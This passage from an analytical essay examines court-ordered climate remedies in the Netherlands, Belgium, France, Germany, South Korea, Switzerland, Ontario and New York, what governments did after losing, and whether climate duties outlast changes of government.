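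The order is only approximate because a court decides separately how much of the policy to set itself and how closely to monitor compliance. In Pakistan, the judges added no target of their own but monitored the government closely, while the Dutch judges in *Urgenda* set a target and appointed nobody to monitor it.

### Declarations, plans and deadlines

In 2015 the association Klimaatzaak ("climate case") and a group of citizens sued Belgium's federal government and its three regions. Almost 60,000 people became claimants. In June 2021 the Brussels Court of First Instance found that the four governments' climate policies breached human rights and the duty of care in the Belgian Civil Code. But it declined to order emissions cuts, reasoning that the pace of cuts and each government's share were political decisions. Slautsky (2024), in *Climate litigation, separation of powers and federalism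 à la belge*, calls this victory primarily symbolic. The court had found the policies unlawful without saying what would make them lawful.

A court can annul a government plan only if a statute already requires one. Ireland's climate law of 2015 required a plan for moving to a low-carbon economy by 2050. In July 2020, in a case brought by the campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment, the Irish Supreme Court quashed the 2017 plan because it was too vague about how to get there. Ministers had to write a more specific plan because the law still required one, but the judges did not tell them which measures to include.

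The German and South Korean courts gave their parliaments a deadline and kept the existing climate laws in force until then. Striking the laws down at once would have removed the targets they did contain. Anyone can see whether a parliament has met its deadline, but it may take another lawsuit to decide whether the new law is good enough.

*From Litigation to Implementation* (Lozada Gomez and Çalı, 2025), a University of Oxford report on climate remedies, groups *Neubauer* and *Urgenda* together as cases in which courts ordered targets. The two cases should be treated separately in the argument about judicial power, because only the Dutch judges, in *Urgenda*, chose the percentage themselves.

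### Holding France to its own targets

French law already contained a target of a 40 per cent cut in emissions by 2030 when the town of Grande-Synthe brought its case to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. In July 2021 the court ordered the government to take "all necessary measures" by March 2022 to meet that target. It kept the case under review and ruled again in May 2023. Because the 2030 deadline was still years away, the judges had to decide whether France was on course to meet it. Ruling on a forecast lets a court step in while there is still time to change policy, but the parties can then dispute every assumption behind the forecast.

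The other French case, the "Case of the Century", concerned emissions France had already released. In 2021 the Administrative Court of Paris held that the state had caused "ecological damage" by failing to meet its climate commitments, and ordered further measures to make up for emissions above the national carbon budget. Suppose a country allows itself 100 units a year for four years but emits 105 each year. Returning to 100 brings it back within its annual limit but leaves the extra 20 units in the atmosphere. To make up for them, it has to emit a total of 20 units less than planned in later years.

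*Litigation Note on Government Framework Cases* (Udell and Tan, 2026) calls cases like these "implementation gap" cases, because the claimants want the state to meet its existing targets. In an "ambition gap" case, the claimants argue that the target itself is too weak. Judges take less political risk when they enforce a target that politicians have already adopted, but a year-end review by Columbia Law School found that courts were still largely deferential when they examined how governments carried out climate policy.

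### Numbers chosen by judges

*Urgenda* was an ambition case, and compliance with its order was easy to check against the national emissions figures. The Dutch government had more than five years to comply, because the order had been in force since 2015, as the Supreme Court of the Netherlands pointed out. Most of that time passed while the government was appealing. Lozada Gomez and Çalı sensibly warn that short deadlines encourage hasty measures, but they count only the year after the final ruling in December 2019.

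In Belgium, Klimaatzaak appealed against the refusal to set a target. On 30 November 2023 the Brussels Court of Appeal ordered the federal government, Flanders and the Brussels region to cut emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. It found no breach by Wallonia, which had met its 2020 target. Klimaatzaak also asked for a penalty of €1 million a month. According to Belga News Agency's *Belgium, Flanders and Brussels condemned for inadequate climate policy*, the court postponed ruling on the penalty until it had emissions figures for 2022 to 2024.

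The Belgian order is harder to enforce than the Dutch one because the 55 per cent target applies to the country as a whole. If Belgium manages only 50 per cent, each government bound by the order can blame the others, or Wallonia, which is not bound by it. The court left the governments to agree on how to divide the cuts. Slautsky points out that without an agreement the judges may have to divide them themselves, which would draw them further into politics.

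Judges occasionally choose the measure as well. According to the Climate Litigation Database, a Brussels court ordered the region in October 2025 to suspend building on undeveloped sites larger than half a hectare while it prepares a new land-use plan, but no later than the end of 2026. This order leaves the region much less choice than a percentage target does, but it is temporary and covers only one area of policy.

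### Courts that appoint a monitor

The commission in *Leghari* had to make sure Pakistan's ministries carried out the national climate policy. Colombia's Supreme Court ordered a similar body for the Amazon, with young people among its members. Brazil's Supreme Court has a permanent office that helps it follow complicated cases and develops indicators to show whether its orders are working.

A judge who has to read emissions reports for years needs a commission's help. But a commission can only report that the water and energy ministries are not cooperating. It cannot merge their budgets or dismiss a minister, so it depends on the court or the government to act on its findings.

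### Ordering a result but not a statute

The Dutch government told the Supreme Court that an order to cut emissions by 25 per cent amounted to an order to legislate, which earlier Dutch case law did not allow. The court began with the ordinary rule of civil law that a judge may order anyone with a legal duty, including the state, to perform it. It treated the ban on ordering legislation as an exception, justified because whether to enact a particular law is a political decision, and because a civil judgment binds only the parties, whereas a statute binds everyone, including people who had no say in the case.

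The Supreme Court held that both justifications apply only when a judge orders the state to pass a law with specific content. Dutch judges can already refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with a binding treaty, or declare that the state is breaking the law by failing to legislate. By the same logic, they can order the state to achieve a goal as long as parliament remains free to decide what the legislation says. The government argued that many of the available measures would require legislation. The court said this made no difference, since the state would still choose the measures and write the laws.

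This works as long as the state has more than one way to reach the goal. Suppose a government must cut emissions by 6 million tonnes. Closing its coal plants would save 6 million, new rules for factories 3 million, reducing livestock 2 million, and a lower speed limit and a waste tax 1 million each. The government can close the coal plants, or keep them open and do everything else, which saves 7 million. But if a court orders a cut of 10 million tonnes, the government has to close the coal plants, because the other measures together don't save enough. Even if the judgment doesn't mention coal, parliament must pass a coal law or leave the state in breach.

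The distinction therefore protects parliament less as the target rises or the deadline approaches. It still protects parliament's choice of who pays. Farmers were not parties to *Urgenda* and the judgment does not bind them, but somebody had to pay for the cuts, whether farmers, drivers or electricity companies. Parliament could choose among them, but could no longer decide that the country would cut emissions by less than 25 per cent. If parliament votes down every measure, a judge may be able to fine the state but cannot make members support a bill.

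The Bonaire order, now facing an appeal, comes closer to the limit on what courts can order because the state can comply only by changing the law. The order probably stays within the Supreme Court's rule because the Hague District Court set no figures, but requiring the state to enact interim targets already determines part of the law's content. A higher court could reasonably find that this goes too far.

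### The democratic objection

Critics of these rulings generally accept that governments must obey the law, but object that rights such as the right to life are so vague that judges end up making policy. Setting a climate target means deciding how fast to cut emissions, whether every sector must contribute and how much flexibility to allow. These decisions affect who loses a job and who pays more for heating. Voters can remove a minister, but not a judge, who gets them wrong. After the Belgian appeal ruling, the Flemish environment minister complained of judicial activism, and Flanders took the case to Belgium's highest court in April 2024.

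Judges also see one problem at a time. A finance minister who spends a billion euros on insulating homes has a billion less for hospitals, and other ministers will point this out, but no one in a climate case represents the patients. India's Supreme Court ran into this difficulty in 2021, when it tried to protect the great Indian bustard, an endangered bird, from power lines. It restricted overhead lines across a vast area and gave the authorities a year to put existing ones underground. The area contained a large share of the country's solar and wind potential, so the order made it harder to replace fossil fuels. The court changed the order in 2024, after the government explained the problem.

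The objection is most serious when a court bases a target on a fundamental right, because an ordinary majority can no longer lower the target. The Brussels Court of Appeal was unusually frank in saying that the danger was so great that "there is no longer any need to arbitrate with other interests", and it gave economic growth and social cohesion as examples. A Belgian party that promised slower cuts to protect jobs could win an election and still be unable to keep its promise lawfully. Although scientists can estimate the warming that slower cuts would cause, they cannot tell voters how many jobs it is worth losing to prevent it.

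### How courts and scholars answer

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands replied that it was applying law the country had already accepted. Government and parliament have wide discretion over emissions but must stay within legal limits, including those in the ECHR. The court considered protecting human rights, even against the government, essential to a democracy under the rule of law.

That is a convincing answer in the Irish and French cases, where the state had adopted the planning duty or the target that the judges enforced. It is less convincing in *Urgenda*, because the politicians who accepted the ECHR agreed to protect life and family life but did not vote for a 25 per cent cut. Parliament also cannot amend a treaty when it dislikes how judges interpret it, as it could with a statute.

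Slautsky prefers to defend the courts by pointing out that parliaments neglect people who cannot vote, including foreigners and future generations, and that the Belgian governments have long failed on climate change. Judges can partly correct this neglect by hearing claims from people who have little influence over legislation.

This argument is a good reason to give someone the job of defending the future, but it does not show that a judge should have it. A parliament could, for example, create an independent commissioner with power to delay bills. The same argument could also justify letting courts decide pensions and public debt, which affect future generations. And it fits *Urgenda* poorly, because that ruling protected current residents, most of whom can vote.

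Courts also reply that they set only a minimum. The Dutch judges ordered the lowest figure in the recognised range. In Belgium, the claimants asked for a cut of 81 per cent, or at least 61 per cent, and the judges ordered 55 per cent. They used scenarios with a 50 per cent chance of staying within 1.5°C, although they could have required a 66 per cent chance. They also relied on studies that give countries with high past emissions a larger share of the remaining carbon budget, a method called grandfathering. They knew that this might be unfair to poorer countries, but left it to politicians to do more.

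This restraint answers the charge that the judges simply imposed the policy they liked best. But setting a minimum also involves political choices. One voter may find a 50 per cent chance of success too risky, while another may find it unnecessarily expensive. The Belgian minimum was also stricter in some respects than EU governments had agreed. EU law required Belgium to cut emissions by 47 per cent in sectors outside the trading scheme and set no separate national figure for sectors inside it, whereas the court applied 55 per cent to the total. Some critics argue that the judges were indirectly questioning the EU's targets and should have consulted the European Court of Justice first.

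The Brussels judges relied heavily on political consensus to justify their figure. Slautsky, who is broadly sympathetic to the ruling, concludes from the angry reaction that this consensus may be "more apparent than real". He would divide responsibility between courts and parliaments issue by issue. That seems right, and the remedies differ enough to make it practical. A judge who enforces a legislated target needs little defence against the democratic objection. Choosing the target is harder to defend, because the judge needs every available reply to that objection and must still make some contestable choices.

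### Which orders governments carry out

Slautsky also warns that when politicians call a ruling activism, they make it easier for governments to ignore it. Lozada Gomez and Çalı provide some evidence on which orders succeed, listing 15 rulings and what followed. By their account, three rulings produced roughly what the judges had asked for. Germany amended its law within three months, Brazil reactivated its climate fund after 13 months, and the Netherlands reached a 25.5 per cent cut in emissions, although critics questioned how genuine it was. Each of these orders required one result that outsiders could check.

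Governments did less well when many agencies had to cooperate for years. Pakistan's commission reported that the authorities had completed 66 per cent of its priority actions by 2017, but Asghar Leghari, who brought the case, doubts that the ruling changed much in practice. In Colombia, officials held the consultations the court had ordered but took no meaningful action against deforestation.

A precise order is not enough to secure compliance, though. Nepal's Supreme Court told the government in 2018 to introduce a new climate law. Parliament passed laws on the environment and forests the following year, but the government remained reluctant to adopt the climate law. Lozada Gomez and Çalı also think compliance may depend on a change of government, as in Brazil. Several of the 15 rulings were too recent to assess for compliance, and Germany and the Netherlands have richer and better-staffed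 administrations than Pakistan or Nepal. The sample therefore cannot show that precise wording caused the better results.

In the University of Oxford's *How can we turn court rulings into real climate action?*, Çalı recommends orders that the responsible institutions can carry out, with regular reports and measurable indicators. A numerical target is easy to measure, but if judges choose the number, it is the remedy most open to the democratic objection.

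## What governments did after losing

A government that loses a climate case may comply formally by doing what the court ordered, such as passing a law before the deadline. It may also change its policy by adopting targets or measures that affect what companies and households do. The country's emissions may end up lower than they would have been without the ruling. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, a parliament can write a new target into law without closing any power stations, and emissions can fall in a recession without any new policy.

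The table compares four countries on these points. The South Korean entries describe the position in June 2026.

| Country | Formal compliance | Policy change | Emissions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, narrowly, in 2020 | Early closure of a coal plant, more subsidies, new taxes | Low in 2020, then higher after the lockdowns |
| Germany | Yes, 18 months early | Higher targets, later weaker rules for each sector | No clear acceleration |
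| South Korea | No, parliament missed the deadline | A new target for 2035 | Too early to tell |
| Switzerland | Disputed | Targets to 2030, in a law that predates the ruling | Too early to tell |

### The Netherlands: a target met by half a point

Mark Rutte was prime minister when the Hague District Court issued the *Urgenda* order in 2015, and he stayed in office until July 2024. He governed with the Labour Party in 2015 and with three other parties from October 2017. The new coalition inherited the order and the appeal against it.

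The government acted mainly after it lost that appeal in October 2018. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* lists the measures. The Hemweg coal plant, which was to run until 2024, had to close by 23 December 2019. The climate minister linked the closure to the appeal ruling in a letter to parliament. Parliament also passed a law to phase out coal power and ended a tax exemption for imported waste. In March 2020 the government doubled that year's green energy subsidies from €2 billion to €4 billion, explicitly to help meet the target.

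Emissions in 2020 were 25.5 per cent below the 1990 level, so the state met the 25 per cent target, but the pandemic kept many people at home that year. A lockdown or a mild winter can easily change a country's emissions by more than half a percentage point, so the state might well have missed the target in an ordinary year. International IDEA, citing a 2023 article, reports that the country later fell short of 25 per cent again, partly because emissions rose when the lockdowns ended. The article can cover only the first year or two after the deadline.

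Some measures came too late to affect emissions in 2020. A wind farm that wins a subsidy in March rarely produces electricity by December. In July 2021 parliament limited coal plants to 35 per cent of their previous carbon dioxide emissions, but only for the years 2022 to 2024. The government lifted this limit in June 2022, when it feared a shortage of Russian gas. The *Urgenda* order required an emissions cut by the end of 2020, so it could not prevent this reversal.

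### Germany: higher targets and repeated lawsuits

Three coalitions have governed Germany since *Neubauer*. The Social Democrats (SPD) were in all three, two of them with the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU).

| Date | Chancellor and coalition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Merkel (CDU/CSU, SPD) | The Constitutional Court rules in *Neubauer* |
| June 2021 | Merkel | Parliament raises the climate targets |
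| October 2023 | Scholz (SPD, Greens, Free Democrats) | The cabinet adopts a climate programme that falls short of the 2030 target |
| May 2024 | Scholz | A Berlin court orders the cabinet to add measures |
| July 2024 | Scholz | A new law loosens the limits on individual sectors |
| January 2026 | Merz (CDU/CSU, SPD) | The Federal Administrative Court upholds the order for the 2030 target |
| March 2026 | Merz | The cabinet adopts a new programme |

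Germany's parliament amended the Climate Change Act on 24 June 2021, eight weeks after the Constitutional Court published its decision. It raised the 2030 target from 55 to 65 per cent below 1990 levels, added a target of 88 per cent for 2040 and moved climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. Parliament went well beyond the court's order, which had left the 55 per cent target in force. International IDEA reports that the environment minister welcomed the ruling as a way to build support for stronger cuts.

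The new targets were easier to adopt than the measures to meet them. Deutsche Umwelthilfe (DUH), an environmental association, sued over the Scholz government's 2023 climate programme, the list of measures that the federal government must draw up by law. The government forecast that these measures would save 900 million tonnes of emissions by 2030, but the target required 1,100 million. In May 2024 the Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg ordered the government to close the gap and to adopt enough measures to keep each sector within its annual limits, except agriculture, which was already on course.

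Two months later an amendment to the Act undid the second half of that victory. Since July 2024 the government has had to take further measures only if projections show total emissions across all sectors above the permitted amount in two consecutive years. DUH and the government agreed that their dispute over the sectors had become pointless, and the court's order on that point lapsed.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a car or a cement works, and the new rule lets the country make its cuts where they cost least. But if transport emissions don't fall for years because power stations are ahead of schedule, drivers may face abrupt restrictions later. The Constitutional Court objected to this kind of postponement in *Neubauer*. Luisa Neubauer, Greenpeace, Germanwatch and about 55,000 citizens are challenging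 the amendment in a new lawsuit.

On 29 January 2026 Germany's Federal Administrative Court rejected the government's appeal, leaving the rest of DUH's victory in place. The judgment, *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2026), holds that the statutory targets bind the government and that a climate programme must contain every measure needed to reach them. The government may choose the measures, but it cannot fill a gap by pointing to what companies, citizens or other EU countries might do.

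The government had changed by then. The next day, the environment minister told parliament that the court had criticised his predecessor's programme, but that the responsibility was now his (speech in the federal government's official bulletin, Bundesregierung 2026). Answering a CDU member, he called the member's arguments legitimate and said the government had a clear legal framework to follow.

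### The programme of March 2026

The Merz government adopted its own climate programme on 25 March 2026, the last day the law allowed. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Klimaschutzprogramm 2026*, it contains 67 measures, including new wind power and support for electric cars, that are supposed to cut emissions by an extra 27 million tonnes in 2030. The government has set aside €8 billion for them over four years.

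Emissions in 2025 were 48 per cent below the 1990 level, having fallen by only 0.9 million tonnes in a year. To reach 65 per cent by 2030, they must now fall by an average of 42 million tonnes a year. The Federal Environment Agency's latest projection was a cut of 62.6 per cent by then. Closing the 17-point gap takes 210 million tonnes of cuts over five years, or about 12 million tonnes per percentage point. The projected shortfall of 2.4 points is therefore about 30 million tonnes in 2030, slightly more than the programme is supposed to save. The government had calculated the programme with older, more favourable data. According to Deutschlandfunk, the environment minister said the new figures had arrived too late.

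The Expert Council on Climate Change, the five-member body that reviews German climate policy, doubts that the programme will save even 27 million tonnes. ecomento's *Expertenrat erwartet Verfehlung der Klimaschutzziele* (2026) reports that the council found the programme does not meet the requirements of the Act. Many of the measures target emissions that emissions trading already limits. The council thinks Germany could still narrowly reach the 2030 target, partly because the economy is weak, but will very probably miss the 2040 target. The government also plans to loosen rules on heating and combustion engines.

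In its 2025 climate report, published by the Bundestag, the government projected that Germany would stay within its total emissions budget to 2030. In May 2026 the council expected Germany to exceed that budget by 60 to 100 million tonnes (Deutschlandfunk, *Klimapolitik der Bundesregierung*, 2026), or five to eight months of emissions from German transport. Under the 2024 rules, the government does not have to act unless the council repeats this finding in 2027.

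Deutsche Umwelthilfe (DUH) has gone back to court with an application to enforce the January judgment and a new lawsuit over the 2026 programme, aimed at the 2040 target (*Neue Klimaklagen gegen die Bundesregierung*). In a separate case about forests and farmland, which DUH won in 2024, it wants the court to threaten the government with a penalty payment (*Rechtswidriges Klimaschutzprogramm*). DUH's *Erfolgreiche Klimaklage gegen Baden-Württemberg* reports that it also won a case against the state government, which must now adopt an immediate climate programme.

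The application to enforce the January judgment faces two difficulties. The judgment concerned the 2023 programme, which the court said applied only until a new one replaced it, and the government adopted a new one eight weeks after the judgment. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht also said that a court cannot examine the government's forecasts in enforcement proceedings. If a programme meets the target according to those forecasts, anyone who thinks they are unrealistic has to bring a new case. The last case took more than two years from the adoption of the programme to the final judgment. At that pace, a final ruling on the 2026 programme would come in the middle of 2028, about two and a half years before the 2030 deadline.

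### South Korea: a missed deadline and a higher target

South Korea's Constitutional Court gave the National Assembly until 28 February 2026 to set emissions targets for 2031 to 2049, and the Assembly missed the deadline. The Assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol in December 2024, and Lee Jae-myung succeeded him in June 2025. Setzer and Higham attribute the missed deadline partly to the political turmoil, which is plausible for the first half of the period. But when Lee took office, his party already had a majority in the Assembly, and almost nine months remained.

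Meanwhile, the government had to submit a new climate plan under the Paris Agreement. After a long public argument in which the ruling featured prominently, it promised to cut net emissions by 53 to 61 per cent from 2018 levels by 2035. Industry had wanted 53 per cent, the cut required by 2035 if emissions fell in a straight line from 2018 to zero in 2050 (17 of the 32 years). Youth and climate groups wanted more, based on the country's fair share of global cuts.

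Youn Sejong, a lawyer who represented the young claimants, believes the target would have been weaker without the ruling. He has an interest in saying so, but Setzer and Higham also link the upper end of the range to the court's decision. The government can still claim success at the lower end, 53 per cent, and the Paris timetable would have required some target for 2035 even if the claimants had lost. The target also doesn't satisfy the court, which asked for legislation covering 19 years.

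To prepare that legislation, a panel of about 300 randomly selected citizens discussed the targets for several weeks and took part in four televised debates. They concluded that the targets should at least match the IPCC's pathway to 1.5°C, with more of the cuts made early. A parliamentary committee received the results in April 2026, and in June the Assembly was still working on the amendment. The panel's advice does not bind the Assembly, but members will find it awkward to argue that voters would never accept early cuts.

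### Switzerland: a government that says it has done enough

After the Strasbourg court ruled against Switzerland in April 2024, both chambers of parliament declared in June that the court had overreached and that Switzerland was already doing enough. In August the Federal Council, the country's government, also maintained that Switzerland met the judgment's requirements. There has been no change of government since the judgment. The council's seven members come from the four largest parties, which have shared power for decades.

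The clearest fault the judges found was that Switzerland had no emissions targets for 2025 to 2030. In March 2024, after the court's cut-off date for evidence but before the judgment, parliament passed a law to halve emissions by 2030. The law took effect in January 2025. The judgment cannot have caused this improvement, but the government could point to it, so its response was not simple defiance.

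The Committee of Ministers did not consider Switzerland's response sufficient. The lack of a carbon budget is harder to resolve, because the government would have to say how much of the world's remaining emissions it claims. The committee can keep the case open for years and criticise the government at each review, but it cannot set the budget itself.

### How researchers look for a ruling's effect

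To show that a ruling worked, a researcher has to show what would have happened without it. In a review of this research for Setzer and Higham, Giuseppe Naglieri explains that this is difficult because elections, energy prices, new science and street protests influence climate policy at the same time as the courts. He also notes that a ruling can strengthen climate policy in one area while provoking a political backlash in another.

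One method is process tracing, in which the researcher works out the steps that must have happened if the ruling caused a decision, then looks for dated evidence of each step and for evidence of other causes. The evidence is strong for the closure of the Hemweg plant. The plant already had a closing date when the government lost its appeal, and a few months later the minister cited that loss when he announced a new date. The ruling did have an effect, but only on the electricity the plant would have produced by 2024. The evidence is weaker for the Dutch Climate Act of 2019, because politicians were already working on it before the final judgment, which probably just added pressure.

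Germany's 65 per cent target falls somewhere in between. Ministers promised a new law as soon as the court published its decision, and parliament passed one within weeks. The ruling almost certainly explains the speed, but it is harder to say how much of the increase it explains. The EU had agreed in December 2020 to raise its own 2030 target from 40 to 55 per cent, so Germany would have had to do more anyway. An election was also due in September 2021, and no large party wanted to look indifferent to a famous ruling.

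Interviews can fill in what the documents leave out, such as whether a finance ministry dropped its objections because it feared losing another case. Averchenkova and colleagues (2024) studied climate framework laws through interviews in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand. Setzer and Higham cite that study as part of the evidence that court cases significantly affected climate policy in France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands. But officials may misremember or give the court too much credit. A minister who always wanted a stricter law may find it convenient to say that the judges left her no choice, and campaigners have an incentive to say that their lawsuit worked. Interviews are most convincing when people on opposite sides give the same account, and they are far more reliable evidence about policy than about emissions.

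Share prices are a more indirect measure. Suppose a coal company's shares normally move in line with the market. If the market rises by 1 per cent on the day of a ruling and the shares fall by 2 per cent, a researcher treats the 3-point difference as the possible effect of the ruling. Naglieri reports that when claimants win framework cases, renewable energy shares tend to rise and coal shares to fall. Because the measurement covers only a few days, slow changes in technology or public opinion cannot explain the result.

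These studies measure what investors expect, which may be wrong. They can also miss an effect that investors anticipated. The Dutch Supreme Court's official advisers had recommended that it reject the government's appeal in *Urgenda*, so investors may have partly reacted before the judgment. A fall in a coal company's value also does not show how much less coal people burned.

Emissions are the hardest outcome to study. Dutch emissions fell 2.5 percentage points further by 2020 than was forecast in 2018. That difference reflects the new measures, the pandemic and errors in the forecast, which had a margin of about 4 points either way. Without a separate estimate for each, nobody can say how many tonnes of emissions the ruling prevented.

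Hartwig (2024) concludes in *Climate Guardians* that Germany's revised law did not lead to a more drastic reduction in emissions, and she blames the government rather than the court. Her evidence dates from 2023, when the law was barely two years old. A slow decline also does not prove that the ruling had no effect, since emissions might have fallen even more slowly under the old targets. The figures for 2025 support her more strongly, because by then the law had been in force for four years and emissions had almost stopped falling. Jendrischik reported in *Deutschland verfehlt sein Klimaziel 2026 wohl erstmals* (September 2026) that Germany would probably miss its annual target for the first time, mainly because of the oil crisis. The pandemic had helped the Dutch government meet its target, while the oil crisis was making Germany's harder to meet, so a single year's emissions are a poor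 guide to a ruling's effect.

Naglieri concludes that researchers cannot yet say with confidence when climate litigation changes things. A project at the University of Bari is examining about 500 cases by combining legal and economic analysis with process tracing, which should at least let researchers compare cases systematically.

### What happened when governments changed

Germany provides the best evidence on whether a climate duty survives an election. Two new coalitions have taken office since 2021, and both kept the targets for 2030, 2040 and 2045. The Merz government lost a case about a programme it had not written and accepted that it had to deal with the consequences. DUH could continue its case when the chancellor changed because its claim was against the German state.

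However, the targets held up better than the rules for enforcing them. The Scholz government, which included the Greens, kept the headline targets but loosened the sector limits. Its successor also kept the targets but planned to weaken measures meant to achieve them. Abandoning a climate target is conspicuous and invites a constitutional challenge. Adopting an optimistic forecast attracts less attention, and the government may be out of office before a court decides whether the forecast was sound.

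The Dutch order remained in force after the 2017 election, but the same prime minister stayed in office until long after its deadline had passed. In South Korea the duty passed to a president from a rival party, who set a new target for 2035, while parliament missed the court's deadline. Switzerland has not had a comparable change of government. None of the four countries has yet elected a government that set out to repeal its climate law, so these cases show how such a duty fares under governments that broadly accept it.

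All four cases are also wins for the claimants, whereas most framework cases in apex courts fail. A fair test would compare these countries with similar ones whose courts rejected the claim. If climate targets rose just as quickly there, the rulings may have mattered less than the politics around them. The comparison could still understate what litigation achieves, because even a failed claim can draw attention to a weak policy.

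The courts also asked for fairly little, which is a further reason for caution. By 2018 the Dutch government expected to fall only two percentage points short of its target. The German and Korean courts required emissions targets for years that were still some way off, and Switzerland had nearly filled the most obvious gap in its climate law before the judgment. Even so, one of the four governments missed its deadline and another disputes that it has anything left to do. A government that obeys an order of this size might not obey one that required it to close an important industry within a few years.

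## What lets a duty outlast a government, and what ends it

A government that wants to bind its successors has a commitment problem. It can pass a law requiring deep emissions cuts by 2035, but whoever governs in 2030 will have the same power to legislate and can repeal it. The later government will also have more reason to repeal the law, because it has to impose the cuts that the earlier one only promised.

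The prospect of repeal weakens a law while it is still in force. Suppose a steelmaker can spend €100 million on a cleaner furnace that will save it €150 million if emissions limits last until 2035 and nothing if they don't. The furnace is worth buying only if the limits have more than a two-in-three chance of lasting. If the managers put the chance at 50 per cent, they will keep the old furnace, and by 2030 the cuts will be harder to make and repeal more tempting. A court that raises the chance to 70 per cent makes the furnace worth buying, even though it cannot guarantee that the law will last.

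The usual way to make a duty outlast a government is to entrench it, which means placing it where an ordinary new majority cannot easily repeal it. But this also makes mistakes harder to correct. How much protection a duty gets depends on where it is placed.

| Where the duty is | Who can change it | What they need | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive plan | The cabinet, a minister or an agency | A decision, sometimes with consultation and published reasons | Days to months |
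| Ordinary statute | Parliament | A simple majority | Weeks, if the government controls the timetable |
| Constitutional right | In Germany, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, which represents the states | Two thirds of the votes in each | Weeks if the votes exist, otherwise perhaps never |
| Treaty | The member states together, though one state can leave alone | Agreement to amend, but only formal notice to leave | A year's notice for the Paris Agreement, six months for the ECHR |

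A duty's legal form can be a poor guide to how long it will last. In March 2025, German parties with the necessary votes changed the constitution's borrowing rules in about two weeks. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms is very hard to amend, but section 33 lets a legislature override several Charter rights by an ordinary majority, for five years at a time. A treaty may not bind a government for long either, since governments can withdraw, as the United States has done twice from the Paris Agreement.

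A duty is safest when it exists in more than one of these places. If Germany's parliament repealed the Climate Change Act, Article 20a of the constitution would still require parliament to protect the climate, and a court could rule that this duty still applied.

### What keeps a duty alive between elections

Claimants sue the state rather than the cabinet, so a new government inherits the case, as Germany's did. Old rulings also support new claims. Setzer and Higham point out that lawsuits to make governments carry out existing climate laws increasingly serve as protective litigation, which defends climate rules against repeal or neglect, and cite the German suits to enforce earlier judgments as an example.

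Claimants in these lawsuits need evidence. Independent advisers such as Germany's Expert Council publish estimates of how far the government will miss its targets, so claimants don't have to prove the shortfall from scratch. But a government can change the laws that produce the evidence. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for every sector except oil and gas, and to suspend oil and gas reporting for ten years, according to Barry and Tigre (2026), in *Climate Litigation Updates (May 29, 2026)*. If companies no longer have to report their emissions, claimants will find it harder to show that emissions are too high.

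In some countries people can challenge the repeal itself. Brazilian constitutional law recognises a principle of non-regression, which forbids the state to weaken environmental protection. American law has no such principle for climate policy, but a federal agency must give defensible reasons for withdrawing a rule. A court can strike down a withdrawal that is "arbitrary and capricious". A legislature usually does not have to give reasons for repealing an ordinary statute.

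### Ontario repeals its target before the hearing

In 2018 Doug Ford's new government in Ontario scrapped the province's emissions trading scheme and weakened its 2030 emissions target. The law that ended the scheme still required the province to have a target and a climate plan. In 2019 seven young people challenged the weaker target under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms in *Mathur v. Ontario*. They lost in 2023, but in 2024 the Court of Appeal for Ontario ordered a new hearing.

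Its reasoning helped the claimants at the time. According to the law firm Bennett Jones (2024), the judges treated the 2018 law as Ontario's voluntary decision to take on the task of fighting climate change. The claimants were therefore not asking the court to impose a new positive obligation, a point that Goodmans' *Climate Change Suits Against the Government* also discusses. They only had to show that Ontario was carrying out the task in a way that violated the Charter. But a province that takes on a duty by passing a law can try to end it by repealing the law.

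The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear Ontario's appeal on 1 May 2025, and the new hearing was due on 1 December. The Pointer's *Ford government will return to court in youth-led charter challenge* (2026) reports that on 25 November the legislature passed Bill 68, which repealed the sections on the target and the plan. Ontario then argued that the case was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide.

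The Asper Centre's *Statement on Ontario's Attempts to Avoid its Climate Change Obligations* criticizes the government for burying the repeal in a sweeping 67-page bill and using a motion to limit debate and amendments. The centre, part of the University of Toronto's law faculty, has intervened in the case and is not neutral. But CHCH, a television station, also reports that the repeal came at the end of the autumn economic statement and went through the legislature in a hurry. The province also had a reason to avoid the hearing. The Asper Centre notes that the claimants had already shown, with expert evidence Ontario did not challenge, that the province's target was weaker than the scientific consensus required.

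After the 2024 ruling, a commentator told National Magazine that any new government would find it politically hard to abandon climate policy completely. The government did not change, but the Ford government repealed its own law seven years after passing it.

The claimants asked the Court of Appeal to reopen the case, but it refused on 5 August 2026. Polyzogopoulos (2026) explains in *Court of Appeal Summaries* that the lower-court judge may still hear the case despite the repeal, with new evidence and arguments. Canadian judges have discretion to decide a moot case, for example if both sides still have reason to argue it fully and the answer would be worth the court's time.

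A ruling on a target that no longer exists would not cut emissions, so the claimants probably need to challenge the repeal as well. They would then have to persuade a judge that the Charter requires Ontario to have a climate target, an argument the 2024 ruling had allowed them to avoid. If they fail, Canadian provinces will have an incentive to have no target, since they can be taken to court over a weak one but not for lacking one. Even if the claimants win, the legislature could use section 33 to override the Charter rights they rely on.

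### New York delays its own climate law

New York's Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act of 2019 requires the state to cut emissions by 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 and by at least 85 per cent by 2050. It gave the state's Department of Environmental Conservation until January 2024 to issue regulations that would achieve these cuts. The department missed the deadline, and a group of NGOs sued it in March 2025.

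The department replied that it had drafted regulations but could not put them into effect because of "extraordinary and damaging costs" to residents. The court held that an agency may not refuse a clear statutory instruction on those grounds, and ordered the department to issue the regulations by February 2026, which left the legislature time to amend the law. The department appealed and obtained a stay, which suspends the order during the appeal. When Setzer and Higham published their account in June 2026, the department had still not issued the regulations, and Governor Kathy Hochul was publicly lobbying for softer targets.

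The court was right to leave the question of cost to the legislature, since its elected members had set the targets knowing they would be expensive. But the ruling protects the 2019 law only from the department. If legislators agree with the governor, they can lower the targets by an ordinary vote, and the case will lose much of its purpose.

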